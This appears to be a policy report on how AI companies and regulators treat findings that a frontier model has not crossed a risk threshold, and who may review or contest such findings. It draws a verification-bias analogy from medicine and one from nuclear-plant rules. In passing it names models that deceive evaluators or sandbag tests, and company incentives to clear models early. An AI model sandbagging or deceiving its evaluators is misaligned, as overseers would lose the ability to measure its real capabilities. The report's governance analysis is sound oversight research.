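Company leaders make the below-threshold finding, but company policies and laws determine who else sees it and who can contest it. These rules differ most in whether outside review depends on the finding. If a company is required to get an outside review only after it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, a mistaken below-threshold finding also removes the requirement for a review that might have caught the mistake.

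### When Anthropic owes an external review

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, company experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision, which they must send with the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some of the evidence might be too sensitive to share so widely. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives an update on such reports every quarter.

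The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after the executives have made it. Anthropic needs their approval only if it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk.

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, meaning that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, but a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself has concluded that it is past the automated-research threshold.

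If Anthropic finds that no model has crossed the threshold, it can therefore withhold the most important evidence without having to get an external review. Outsiders are least able to check this kind of finding. The rule also doesn't cover the weapons thresholds, so external review would not be mandatory even if Anthropic found that a model could replace the world's leading weapons specialists.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the stronger protections when the company was unsure whether a model crossed a capability threshold. Under version 3.4, the duty of external review arises only if the company concludes that a model crosses the threshold, so doubt does not trigger it.

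Anthropic would have to share the report with the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and could redact it only as needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It would ask the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, covering the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. The Trust would have to approve the reviewers, who could have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there.

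Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. This is the only provision that could send a below-threshold finding to outsiders against the executives' wishes. The Next Web reported on 15 August, the day after Anthropic published its latest report, that the Trust had not requested a review. Even if the Trust requested one, it could be private, so the public might never learn the result.

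Anthropic's policy requires it to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This check is limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could establish that a report came out on time and reached the board, but would not assess whether the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic's duty to publish depends much less on the finding. In every Risk Report, the company must cover all its publicly released models, whether or not they have crossed a threshold, and give its reasoning on each kind of threat. For internal models, more depends on the company's judgement. A report must include one only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous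 research automatically meets this test. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

### The threshold met without a model that met it

It can be hard to tell whether the duty of external review applies. On 2 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet the automated-research threshold. It also disclosed that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened, according to the Ghosts in the Machine news digest *Anthropic* (2026). If a review is due only once the company notices that it has crossed the threshold, noticing late delays the review.

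Eight days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus again. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had determined that it met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assessment concerns a single model and the determination concerns the direction of the company's research.

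The external review rule does not fit this situation well because it applies to a report that covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any model is past it. Under a literal reading, a company could announce that it had met the threshold and still owe no review.

There is also a good case for the opposite reading. Under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. This test describes a company's research as a whole. No model could meet it alone, so a rule that applied only once a single model met it would make little sense. The policy's plan for this threshold also includes external review of Risk Reports by at least one "disinterested" expert party, with no mention of redactions. But according to a footnote, the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere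 in the policy. The company will have to choose a reading by mid-February 2027, when the next Risk Report is due.

In its August report, Anthropic found that none of its models met the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, and if the August report was significantly redacted, there was already a case for a mandatory review in August. The rule did not apply because Anthropic had found that the threshold was not met.

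The public version of the August report, which put the acceleration below twofold, also conveyed less doubt than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody could measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The private report showed that the company was very close to its threshold and unsure which side it was on.

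Anthropic can also affect whether review is required by rewriting the threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. In its notes on the change, Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the newly worded policy with METR's evidence and thought the threshold looked "already" crossed.

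### Reviews that no rule required

Anthropic has let outsiders review much more than its policy requires. METR reviewed the February finding on Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage report on the same model, and has since published two reviews of parts of the August report. Because these reviews are voluntary, the company and the reviewer set the terms between themselves.

Those terms changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have cut any part of the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

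For the reviews of 5 November, METR had much better access. Besides the private report, Anthropic provided metrics on model training and computing power use, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts, and it let METR interview staff. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

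Readers of that assessment have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR had less reason to prefer a particular answer, but readers still can't check the argument. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

The reviews were also slow. The misalignment review appeared 67 days after the August report, and the automated research review 83 days after it. Under the mandatory procedure, Anthropic would have asked the reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. In November, METR was judging models as they had stood in mid-July, although Anthropic had since published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

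Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the misalignment section before publication. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review called the section largely faithful but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't fully address them. A model reviewing an assessment of itself is hardly independent, as the review acknowledged. But a mandatory external review would have to include comments like the objection about redaction, and the public learned of this one only because Anthropic chose to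 publish it.

Anthropic now wants outside evaluators to work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Access like METR's could be especially useful for below-threshold findings, because an evaluator could examine a finding while the company was still making it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests run on a finished model just before its release come too late for some of the most severe dangers, which may arise while a company is using the model internally.

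Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The external review rule in Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture would probably pass that test because it has many other clients, but a small non-profit that lived on fees from AI companies might not.

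### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a finding, and the chief executive or an appointee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it. These powers apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, but everyone who holds them is part of the company.

Outside assessment under the Preparedness Framework depends on OpenAI's judgement. Third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI may seek outside testing of safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold. Crossing that threshold therefore makes outside testing of the safeguards more likely, but the framework does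 not require an outside review of the decision, even when a model is found to be below the threshold.

The framework provides for publication in both cases. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also publishes information about the safeguards. OpenAI may summarise or redact any of this.

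OpenAI goes well beyond these requirements. METR, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have all tested its recent models. Most of this work examines what a model can do or how it behaves, rather than OpenAI's argument that the model is below a threshold. An outside tester may report a low score without knowing what other evidence the advisory group had or how it settled a disagreement. METR came closer to reviewing the argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it gave its own view on whether the model had reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement. The rules may soon change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

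In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind named three internal bodies that might approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The April 2026 edition refers only to the appropriate governance function, so an outsider cannot tell from the text which body signs off on a finding that a model is below a critical level.

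Under the 2025 framework, the company also aimed to share information with government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It made no similar promise about a model it found to be just below that level. The company's alert thresholds partly make up for this, but they do not bring in an outside reviewer.

### California and New York

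California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Because these criteria are based on computing power and revenue, a developer that finds its models are weak is still covered.

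The law leaves the finding to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it uses third parties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part, whether or not it finds that the model has reached a threshold.

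A developer could comply with California's SB 53 by reporting that no third party took part in its risk assessment. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that provision. No state official has to approve a finding before the developer releases the model. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use, every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule. This gives the office some information about models that the public can't use and may never hear about.

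SB 53 gives outsiders one way to challenge a finding. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that hid a test showing that its model had crossed a threshold could be liable, but one that tested poorly but honestly would probably not be. The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report serious dangers. These employees may be the only people who know that a published finding left something out.

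Whether the duty to follow a published framework makes a company's own promises legally binding depends on which document the company uses to comply. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If it broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, such as the one on external review, it would not necessarily break the law.

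Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature made New York's RAISE Act similar to SB 53. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that ban, the state could have argued that a below-threshold finding was wrong and the release therefore illegal. The amended law relies on published frameworks and disclosure instead, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

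New York will be stricter than California in a few respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York, like California, will not require an independent reviewer to examine a company's finding.

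### The European Union

Capability findings have a smaller role under the EU's AI Act. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests. It must also assess the model's risks, whatever the results of the capability tests, and reduce them. Its other duties include reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

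Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the model fails every test of whether it can help with weapons or hacking. Under a company policy, that result might be enough to release the model with no new safeguards. Under SB 53, the model would not be a frontier model, because its training used less than a third of the computing power needed to qualify. In the EU, the provider would still have to carry out the full assessment, with the failed tests as part of the evidence.

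A provider can seek to avoid these duties by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a below-threshold finding, but the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The legal test is also different, because it is whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models. A company at the frontier could therefore hardly win by showing that all frontier models were still too weak to be dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it used less computing power than the presumption requires, including after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts.

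Most leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers still define risk levels by capability, but they must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements in the model. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer be valid. Barrett and colleagues asked for something similar in Google DeepMind's scheming case.

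The Code has stricter rules on elicitation than the American laws. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, including through sandbagging. They must put in at least as much effort as realistic attackers could, and at least as much as the company expects from ordinary users. The Code mentions extra computing power, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning as possible methods. A developer that gave a model far fewer tokens than an attacker could pay for would have trouble showing that it met this standard.

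Developers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. It can also go ahead without them if it searches early enough and finds no suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

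To use the second exception, the developer must show that the new model creates no materially different routes to harm, scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, and has no known differences from it that are likely to increase the risk. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full process, including a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published.

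Here the EU system does let a finding remove a duty of outside review. The exception saves effort where a new model is plainly weaker, but it has the usual weaknesses of findings by comparison, and an older reference model may never have gone through the full process. The exception still requires more than a company's bare statement that a model has not advanced the frontier. The developer has to compare scores and account for known differences, and it can't use a reference model if it has reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

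The assessment goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in a document called a Model Report. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A European official can therefore learn much more about a below-threshold finding than a reader of system cards can.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. If it finds serious risks, it can require the provider to reduce them or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, even if the developer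 hasn't announced that the model crossed a threshold.

The Commission can evaluate a model but is not required to check every assessment it receives, so it may receive many below-threshold findings without testing them. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout development, but it is unclear how far the law applies to models that a company uses only to speed up its own research, which are the models that automated-research thresholds mainly concern.

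Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that American law should go further. Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. As of early December 2026, a company's duties still differ considerably from one regime to another:

| Regime | Who makes the finding | Who must see it | Who outside management can challenge it | Does outside review depend on the finding? |
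| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, Trust, at least 200 staff; public in redacted form | The Trust, by requesting a review | Yes, unless the Trust requests one |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board committee has access; public summary for major releases | The board | No review is mandatory either way |
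| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | An unnamed governance function | Not specified for outsiders | Nobody named | No review is mandatory either way |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Public, in summary; a state office for internal use | Attorney general, if a statement is misleading | No review is mandatory either way |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Public, through required disclosures | Attorney general and a new state office | No review is mandatory either way |
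| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer; the Commission decides on exemptions from systemic-risk duties | The AI Office | The Commission, prompted by its scientific panel or by complaints | Mostly no, but "similarly safe" models need no outside evaluators |

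## Why a crossing gets more scrutiny than a finding of no crossing

Most of these regimes don't require outside review of a company's decision, whether or not it finds a crossing. In practice, a crossing still attracts much more attention. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, it informed the White House, stopped some of its work and published evidence in stages. It did not give its finding that a later Astra was below Critical for self-improvement a separate section in the system card. Anthropic's findings on automated research are the main exception, because METR has reviewed them in depth.

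### Few reviewers and many harmless models

Most AI models are too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, and few people are qualified to check whether a particular model could. METR lists 15 reports on models' capabilities since March 2023. Nine are from 2025 and only two from 2026, when it was also reviewing companies' own risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, and it worked with the developers on 12 of the 15 reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that thorough audits cost more than light ones and will always cost something, so somebody has to decide where to spend the effort.

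A crossing also gives reviewers more to examine than a below-threshold finding, which brings no new protections to test. After a crossing, the developer has to add protections and, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, evaluate how well they work. Outsiders have good reason to try to get around those protections before attackers do.

This is the best justification for uneven scrutiny, and it works well for a small model that resembles dozens of harmless ones, but it is much weaker for a frontier model near a threshold. A review is most useful where it could change a decision. When a company has declared a crossing and added safeguards, reviewers can help improve the safeguards or show that they are unnecessary, but when it has wrongly cleared a model, a review may be the only thing that leads it to add any.

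### No date and no document

A crossing happens on a particular day. The company then has to write another document, meet its own requirements before release and often make an announcement, so reviewers and journalists know what to ask for and when. After a below-threshold finding, the company releases the model as planned.

Companies designed their procedures this way and could change them. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, cover its public models on a regular schedule, whether or not any has crossed a threshold. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that three to six months between reports is a long time when new models come out every two months. He also pointed out that the policy doesn't require a report to be complete before a release. It helps that Anthropic compares new models with the last report, but an outside review that arrives after a release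 can't affect the decision to release.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders learn little about these models by testing public products.

### Who gains from a negative finding

Anthropic has acknowledged that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a crossing. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, and the company cited this incentive as one justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict across the industry, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model too early so that it is released on time.

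A company's incentives should affect how readily outsiders believe each kind of statement. They don't show that any particular finding was wrong, and Astra shows that a company can act against its immediate interests. But a company that declares a crossing is usually admitting something that will delay its work and cost it money. It may enjoy the publicity about how capable its model is, but it seldom has much reason to invent a crossing. A company that finds no crossing is reaching the conclusion that suits it. Reviewers who gave most attention to the statements that most needed checking would begin with below-threshold findings on frontier models.

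Anthropic's rewrite of its policy weakened the incentive to find no crossing by reducing the consequences of a crossing. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz made the same complaint, because the policy requires a strong argument for safety and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also saw a danger in the obvious alternative, a government veto over releases, because the government could use it as leverage over the companies.

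Outsiders can usually test an unreleased AI model only if the company gives them access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, toys and drugs, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products as safe. It argues that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because METR tested three sets of Chinese models without their developers' involvement, and the UK government has its own testers.

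### What secrecy explains

Brundage and colleagues accept that some of the evidence behind a finding is too sensitive to publish. But they point out that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people hired to break into computer systems to find weaknesses). AI companies have begun to do this too. According to Forkast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 followed a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

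The need for secrecy therefore explains why the public sees so little of the evidence, but it is a poor reason to keep that evidence from a vetted reviewer. It also doesn't explain why crossings get more scrutiny, because evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon is at least as dangerous to publish as evidence that it cannot.

### The defence of the present arrangement

Companies already have strong reasons to get these findings right. A company that cleared a dangerous model could face public anger, lawsuits and, in California, penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its customers and investors might also lose confidence in all its other statements about safety.

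Employees can object before any of this happens, and at Anthropic many of them see the unredacted Risk Report. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who was struck by how critical an internal team had been of the company's sabotage report. Once a model is public, users may expose a mistake, and independent researchers can test the model without asking permission.

Outside reviewers have weaknesses too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at a US government centre for AI safety were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Leading companies have promised evaluators access to their operations, but access alone does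 not guarantee useful results, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A company could reasonably object to delaying a release for a low-quality review.

These protections work best against mistakes that somebody can see. A company suffers reputational damage or legal penalties only after someone has discovered the error, and the law may excuse an honest one. Employees can object if a report hides or misdescribes a result, but they can't report an ability that nobody has elicited. Brundage and colleagues also cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves. Public use, which helped confirm the finding about Claude Opus 4.6, reveals little about weapons and nothing about internal models.

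The doubts about outside reviewers are serious, but they apply just as much to reviews of crossings, so they justify choosing reviewers carefully rather than reviewing mainly crossings.

### Verification bias

If reviewers examine only the models that a company has flagged, nobody can measure how often the company misses a crossing. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on a simpler one.

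*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a cut-off, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. The paper also works through an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. All those with abnormal scans are urged to have a biopsy, while few of the others have one.

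| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Found to have cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Biopsies confirm 55 cancers, and the scan had flagged 50 of them, so it seems to detect 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, and some flagged patients didn't have one either. If the patients without biopsies have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, the 5 cancers found after normal scans represent about 50, and the 50 found after flagged scans represent about 67. The scan then detects only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

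A large American trial shows how misleading such figures can be. Its researchers recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer after seven years, even if his PSA was low. Using those biopsies, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues calculated in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* that a PSA cut-off of 4.1 caught only 20.5% of cancers. It correctly cleared 93.8% of the men without cancer, so a doctor who looked only at false alarms would have thought the test was excellent.

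A missed case isn't always dangerous. Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals* reports a caution that prostate cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant, and that finding them earlier may not help. Similarly, a model that has only just crossed a threshold may add little danger. But researchers learned which cancers the PSA test missed by doing biopsies on men with low scores, and someone would have to look for a company's missed crossings to tell how serious they are.

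Doctors also have a better reason to leave negative results unchecked. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that it may be clinically or ethically wrong to give every patient the same definitive test. Reviewing an AI model injures nobody, though it takes experts' time and may delay a release. The bias is still easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

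The same pattern can arise inside an AI company before outsiders are involved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group may request deep dives for Critical capabilities when automated tests suggest that a model may have reached that level or be close to it. A model that does badly on the automated tests because of weak elicitation is therefore less likely to get the fuller tests that might expose the mistake.

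### An example with 100 models

Suppose 20 of 100 models have crossed a threshold. The developers' tests flag 12 of the 20, along with 4 of the 80 that have not crossed.

| | Crossed | Not crossed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Cleared | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The tests missed 8 of the 20 crossings, but outside reviewers who see only the 16 flagged models cannot tell. They learn that the developers were right about 12 of those models, and the tests look cautious because every error the reviewers know about is a false alarm. The reviewers would have seen the same thing if the tests had missed no crossings, or 30, so reviewing the flagged models more carefully would not reveal the missed ones.

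Now suppose the reviewers also choose 20 of the 84 cleared models at random, and that their review always detects a crossing. The chance that all 20 come from the 76 correctly cleared models is 76/84 × 75/83 × … × 57/65, or about 10%, so the reviewers have about a 90% chance of finding at least one miss. If they had time for only 16 reviews in total and used eight of them on cleared models, they would still have about a 57% chance of finding at least one.

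A single miss proves that the tests can fail. To estimate how often they fail, the reviewers can scale up from the sample, as Cronin and Vickers did with the biopsies. Two misses among 20 models suggest about eight among 84. The estimate depends heavily on luck:

| Misses found in the 20 reviews | Chance of this result | Estimated misses among all 84 | Estimated share of crossings the tests catch |
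| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 4 | 74% |
| 2 | 33% | 8 | 59% |
| 3 | 20% | 13 | 49% |
| 4 or more | 9% | 17 or more | 42% or less |

The true figure is 60%, but the reviewers have only about a one-in-three chance of getting an estimate close to it. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their own example, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raised the scan's estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. Even if the reviewers found no misses in a sample of 20, there could still be as many as ten among the 84 models, at 95% confidence.

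### How far the example carries over

Real reviewers have far fewer models to work with. If a company had cleared eight models and one of them had in fact crossed the threshold, reviewing two at random would find it only a quarter of the time. Reviewers could combine results from several companies and years, but the thresholds and tests would differ, and the average might not describe any company's tests accurately.

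Findings about different models also depend on each other when developers clear new models by comparing them with an earlier one, a practice the Frontier Model Forum calls common. This makes the results a poor basis for predicting future results. If eight misses all came from one misjudged model, they would represent a single mistake, which the next year's tests might repeat many times or not at all. The 90% figure is unaffected because it depends only on how many of the 84 models are misses.

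The assumption of a perfect review is the least realistic, since even biopsies miss cancers. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites research in which a 12-sample biopsy detected between 36% and 53% of all prostate cancers, though it detected 80% of the clinically significant ones. If an AI review detected each crossing only half the time, the chance of finding at least one miss in the 20 models would fall from 90% to about 64%.

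That calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the company's. If both used the same weak elicitation, the reviewers might clear all eight missed models again, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Reviewers with better methods may still be unable to tell which side of a threshold a model is on, because many thresholds require judgement. METR remained unsure about Anthropic's July models even after studying the company's internal evidence.

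## Ways to check a decision that no safety case is needed

People in other regulated fields also decide many times a year that something does not need a full safety review. Laws on nuclear plants, construction projects and some AI products allow such decisions but attach conditions, such as written reasons, inspections and fines. Some of these conditions would suit frontier AI models, but others depend on things that AI lacks.

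### Changes to a nuclear plant

The operator of an American nuclear plant must submit a safety analysis report to get a licence. The report describes the plant and analyses the accidents that could happen there, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews it before issuing the licence. After that, the operator keeps changing equipment and procedures. The NRC can't approve every change in advance, so Section 50.59 of its regulations lets the operator work out which changes need approval.

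The rule has eight criteria, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives in full. An operator must ask for approval if a change would:

- increase, by more than a minimal amount, the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed, or the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment (four criteria);
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria);
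- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- depart from the methods of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

If none of these applies, and the change doesn't affect the operating limits written into the licence, the operator can go ahead. It must write down why it didn't need approval, keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC summaries at least every 24 months.

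Most changes never reach the eight criteria, because operators first screen out those that could not harm a safety function. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) cites a 2015 estimate by NRC staff that operators did about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year. The criteria alone led to about one request for approval per site every ten years. At a site with a single reactor, that is one request for every 4,750 screenings. Such a low rate could mean that nearly all the changes were harmless or that operators were too lenient. But unlike the outside reviewers of AI models, NRC inspectors regularly check samples of operators' decisions that no approval was needed.

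Until 1999, the NRC called a change that needed its approval an "unreviewed safety question". The definition covered any change that might make an accident more likely or more serious, might create a new type of accident, or would reduce a margin of safety. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) dropped the term because people were confusing whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it. Nuclear operators are supposed to establish that a change is safe before they apply the eight criteria for NRC review. An AI developer often has no separate safety argument, so it has to rely on the below-threshold finding to decide both questions.

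### What the nuclear rule missed at San Onofre

In 2010 and 2011, the operator of the San Onofre plant in California replaced the steam generators in two reactors. It concluded that it needed approval only for some related changes to the licence, which was normal. By 2014, operators had replaced steam generators at 53 American plants under section 50.59, and had made only six replacements after a licence amendment.

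On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found that more than 100 tubes were worn from rubbing against each other. The leak was tiny, and the estimated dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the yearly limit. But the operator never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it closed both for good.

A design error made conditions inside the generators harsher than the designers expected. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, pointed out that nobody had recognised the error, so the operator's evaluation did not account for it. They concluded that the rule was still adequate because its purpose is to decide which changes the NRC reviews, not to check designs. This defence is fair, but it also describes a weakness that below-threshold findings share. If the testers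 have underestimated a model, a company can apply its criteria faithfully and still reach the wrong answer.

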